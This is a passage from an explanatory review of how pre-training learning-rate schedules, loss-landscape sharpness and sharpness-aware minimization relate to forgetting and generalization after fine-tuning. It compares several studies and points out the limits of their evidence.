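| 1 billion | Longer pre-training and mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

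In every row, the constant-rate model was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Two of the 8-billion-weight models had a constant rate in pre-training and differed only in mid-training. The one whose rate decayed in mid-training scored 2.1 points higher than the other before fine-tuning and 2.5 points lower after it.

These scores include instruction following, which fine-tuning teaches, and general knowledge, which it may damage. They show that the final models were better overall, but not how much of the improvement came from learning more and how much from forgetting less.

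Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian during pre-training of the 1-billion-weight models. The models with decaying learning rates ended up about two to three times as sharp as the one with a constant rate, on both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. This fits the stability limit, which lets sharpness rise as the learning rate falls.

Across the 1-billion-weight models, sharpness after pre-training had a Pearson correlation of −0.709 with performance after fine-tuning. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.) The negative sign means that flatter models tended to perform better, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. But there were only seven pre-training schedules. If sharpness and performance were unrelated, seven independent models would give a correlation outside ±0.75 about 5% of the time, so −0.709 is suggestive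 at best.

The better scores may instead come from the lower learning rate used in fine-tuning. A model pre-trained without learning-rate decay can still reduce its loss quickly once the rate drops, and fine-tuning typically uses a lower rate than pre-training. Such a model could therefore improve more during fine-tuning even if flatness had no effect. This explanation doesn't work for the SAM experiments of Watts and colleagues, in which both optimizers followed the same learning-rate schedule.

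If flatness does help, a higher learning rate in pre-training reduces forgetting by giving fine-tuning a flatter starting point. A higher rate in fine-tuning also tends to give a flatter final model, but it increases forgetting because it overwrites more pre-trained features. Sharpness could therefore correlate positively with forgetting among models that differ in pre-training and negatively among models that differ in fine-tuning.

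### A test in which decay did not raise sharpness

Rofin and colleagues looked for the same effect in checkpoints that developers had saved while training public models. The Hessian would have taken too much compute to calculate, so they added tiny random perturbations to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In a model with only 14 million weights, this measure closely followed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

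Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were pre-trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of training and fell at the end. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting also jumped where the learning rate began to fall.

The timing is striking, but each checkpoint was fine-tuned for 500 steps rather than to the same loss, so the sharper checkpoints may have forgotten more partly because they learned faster, as the sharp copy did in the two-weight example. Developers also often change the training data when they lower the learning rate, so it is hard to tell which change raised sharpness.

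Rofin and colleagues therefore tried to produce the effect themselves. They took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from step 3.8 million and trained it for 2,000 more steps in two separate runs. One kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly.

They suggest two reasons for this result. They had switched to a different training dataset, which could have disturbed sharpness in both runs, and 2,000 steps may have been too few. The experiment had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs, so they didn't extend it. They acknowledge that they can't claim decay causes the rise in sharpness.

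I give this failed test less weight than the results of Yano and colleagues, who varied the learning-rate schedule over whole pre-training runs on the same data. Cohen and colleagues also saw sharpness rise as soon as they cut the learning rate in a small network. Decay probably does make language models sharper over a full-length run, but the SmolLM3 result is a reason to doubt that a short decay always does.

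### How large a step the pre-training loss tolerates

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, developed a measure that takes less compute and works for larger models. They try different learning rates along the direction of the next update to find the lowest one at which the loss would rise, called the critical learning rate. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by this rate. In OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness fell early in pre-training, then rose throughout the rest of pre-training and mid-training.

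To study forgetting, they compute the update from the fine-tuning data but check whether it raises the pre-training loss. If d is the update direction, so that the weights move by −ηd, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the pre-training loss, a quadratic approximation gives

relative critical sharpness ≈ dᵀHd / (d·g)

When the updates came mostly from mathematical data, this value was about ten times higher for the pre-training loss than for the losses on other tasks. Fine-tuning on mathematics can therefore start to worsen the pre-training loss at a much lower learning rate than it takes to worsen the others.

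But relative critical sharpness can be high even when curvature isn't. Its denominator, d·g, measures how well the update agrees with the direction that would improve the pre-training loss. If dᵀHd is 20, reducing d·g from 0.01 to 0.001 raises relative critical sharpness from 2,000 to 20,000 with the same curvature. The tenfold difference could therefore come from a conflict between the two tasks as much as from a sharp starting point.

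This also suggests that changing the direction of the updates could reduce forgetting without flattening the starting weights. When Kalra and colleagues added pre-training data to the mathematical data, relative critical sharpness for the pre-training loss fell. The values for different tasks were equal when pre-training data made up about 70% of the mixture. They then trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates, and the best compromise used about 60% pre-training data, close to the predicted 70%.

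The best way to fine-tune depended on the goal. Scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, were typically highest with little pre-training data and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the region where its pre-training loss stayed low. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, held up best when the model stayed inside that region. A starting point that resists forgetting helps the model keep old abilities, but someone who cares only about mathematics may accept losing some of them.

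### Learning new classes from a few examples

Li, Trapp and colleagues looked more directly at learning new tasks in *Flatness Improves Backbone Generalisation in Few-shot Classification*. They studied few-shot classification, in which a network must learn new classes from a few labelled images. They trained ResNet-18 networks with either SAM or ordinary training and used them as backbones, which supply the features for later tasks. They adapted the backbones with either SUR, which combines features from several backbones, or TSA, which adds small trainable layers to one.

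The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets used to train the backbones and five that were not. The test classes were new in every case.

| Adaptation method | Datasets | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | Used in training | 75.99% | 77.67% |
| TSA | Not used in training | 76.84% | 78.56% |
| SUR | Used in training | 77.58% | 78.71% |
| SUR | Not used in training | 63.71% | 63.34% |

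SAM helped in three of the four comparisons. With TSA, more than 60% of the gain on the datasets not used in training came from one dataset of traffic signs, where SAM raised accuracy by 5.3 points. The average gain on the other four datasets was 0.8 points.

SAM probably produced these gains by improving the backbone's features, as it seems to do in other image classifiers. The forgetting formula can't explain them, because both methods leave the backbone's weights unchanged during adaptation. The experiment compares training methods, so it doesn't show that the backbone's flatness caused the gains.

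Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss on new tasks. It depends on the gap between the lowest SAM loss and the lowest ordinary training loss, how different the new data are, and terms for sampling error. Like other upper bounds, it doesn't show which backbone will do better. They treat the effect of the added layers as negligible because these layers contain less than 1% of the weights. That assumption is doubtful because ordinary backbones did 13 points better with TSA than with SUR on the datasets not used in training.

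### Does pre-training lead to flatter solutions?

The comparisons so far have been between different pre-trained models. If flatness explains why pre-training helps, fine-tuned models should also end up flatter than models trained from scratch, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Hao et al. and Mehta et al. both found flatter minima when training started from pre-trained weights. Hao et al. also plotted the training path. When training started from random weights, its direction in the first few epochs differed from the one it eventually followed, and on one dataset the path had to cross a region of higher loss. From pre-trained weights, the path was much straighter, and continuing in the direction of the first epoch tended to lead to a good region. This suggests that the pre-trained weights were already near a wide basin of the fine-tuning loss.

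However, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that image transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k generalized better than those trained only on ImageNet, even though the pre-trained models had higher worst-case sharpness.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the comparisons differ in at least two ways:

- Starting point. Hao and colleagues compared random weights with pre-trained ones. Both groups of image transformers had a long first stage of training, so that comparison shows the effect of more varied pre-training data, not of having a first stage.
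- Scale. The BERT plots cover distances as long as the whole fine-tuning path. The worst-case measure looks at very small changes to each weight, such as 0.2%. A basin can be wide at the larger scale and still curve steeply in a few directions near the solution.

Watts and colleagues found that models became sharper along the fine-tuning direction as the number of pre-training tokens increased, although more slowly with SAM. On three of their five datasets, the AdamW models with 60 million weights eventually reached a point where further pre-training improved the original model but made it forget more after fine-tuning. The SAM models did not reach such a point within the range tested.
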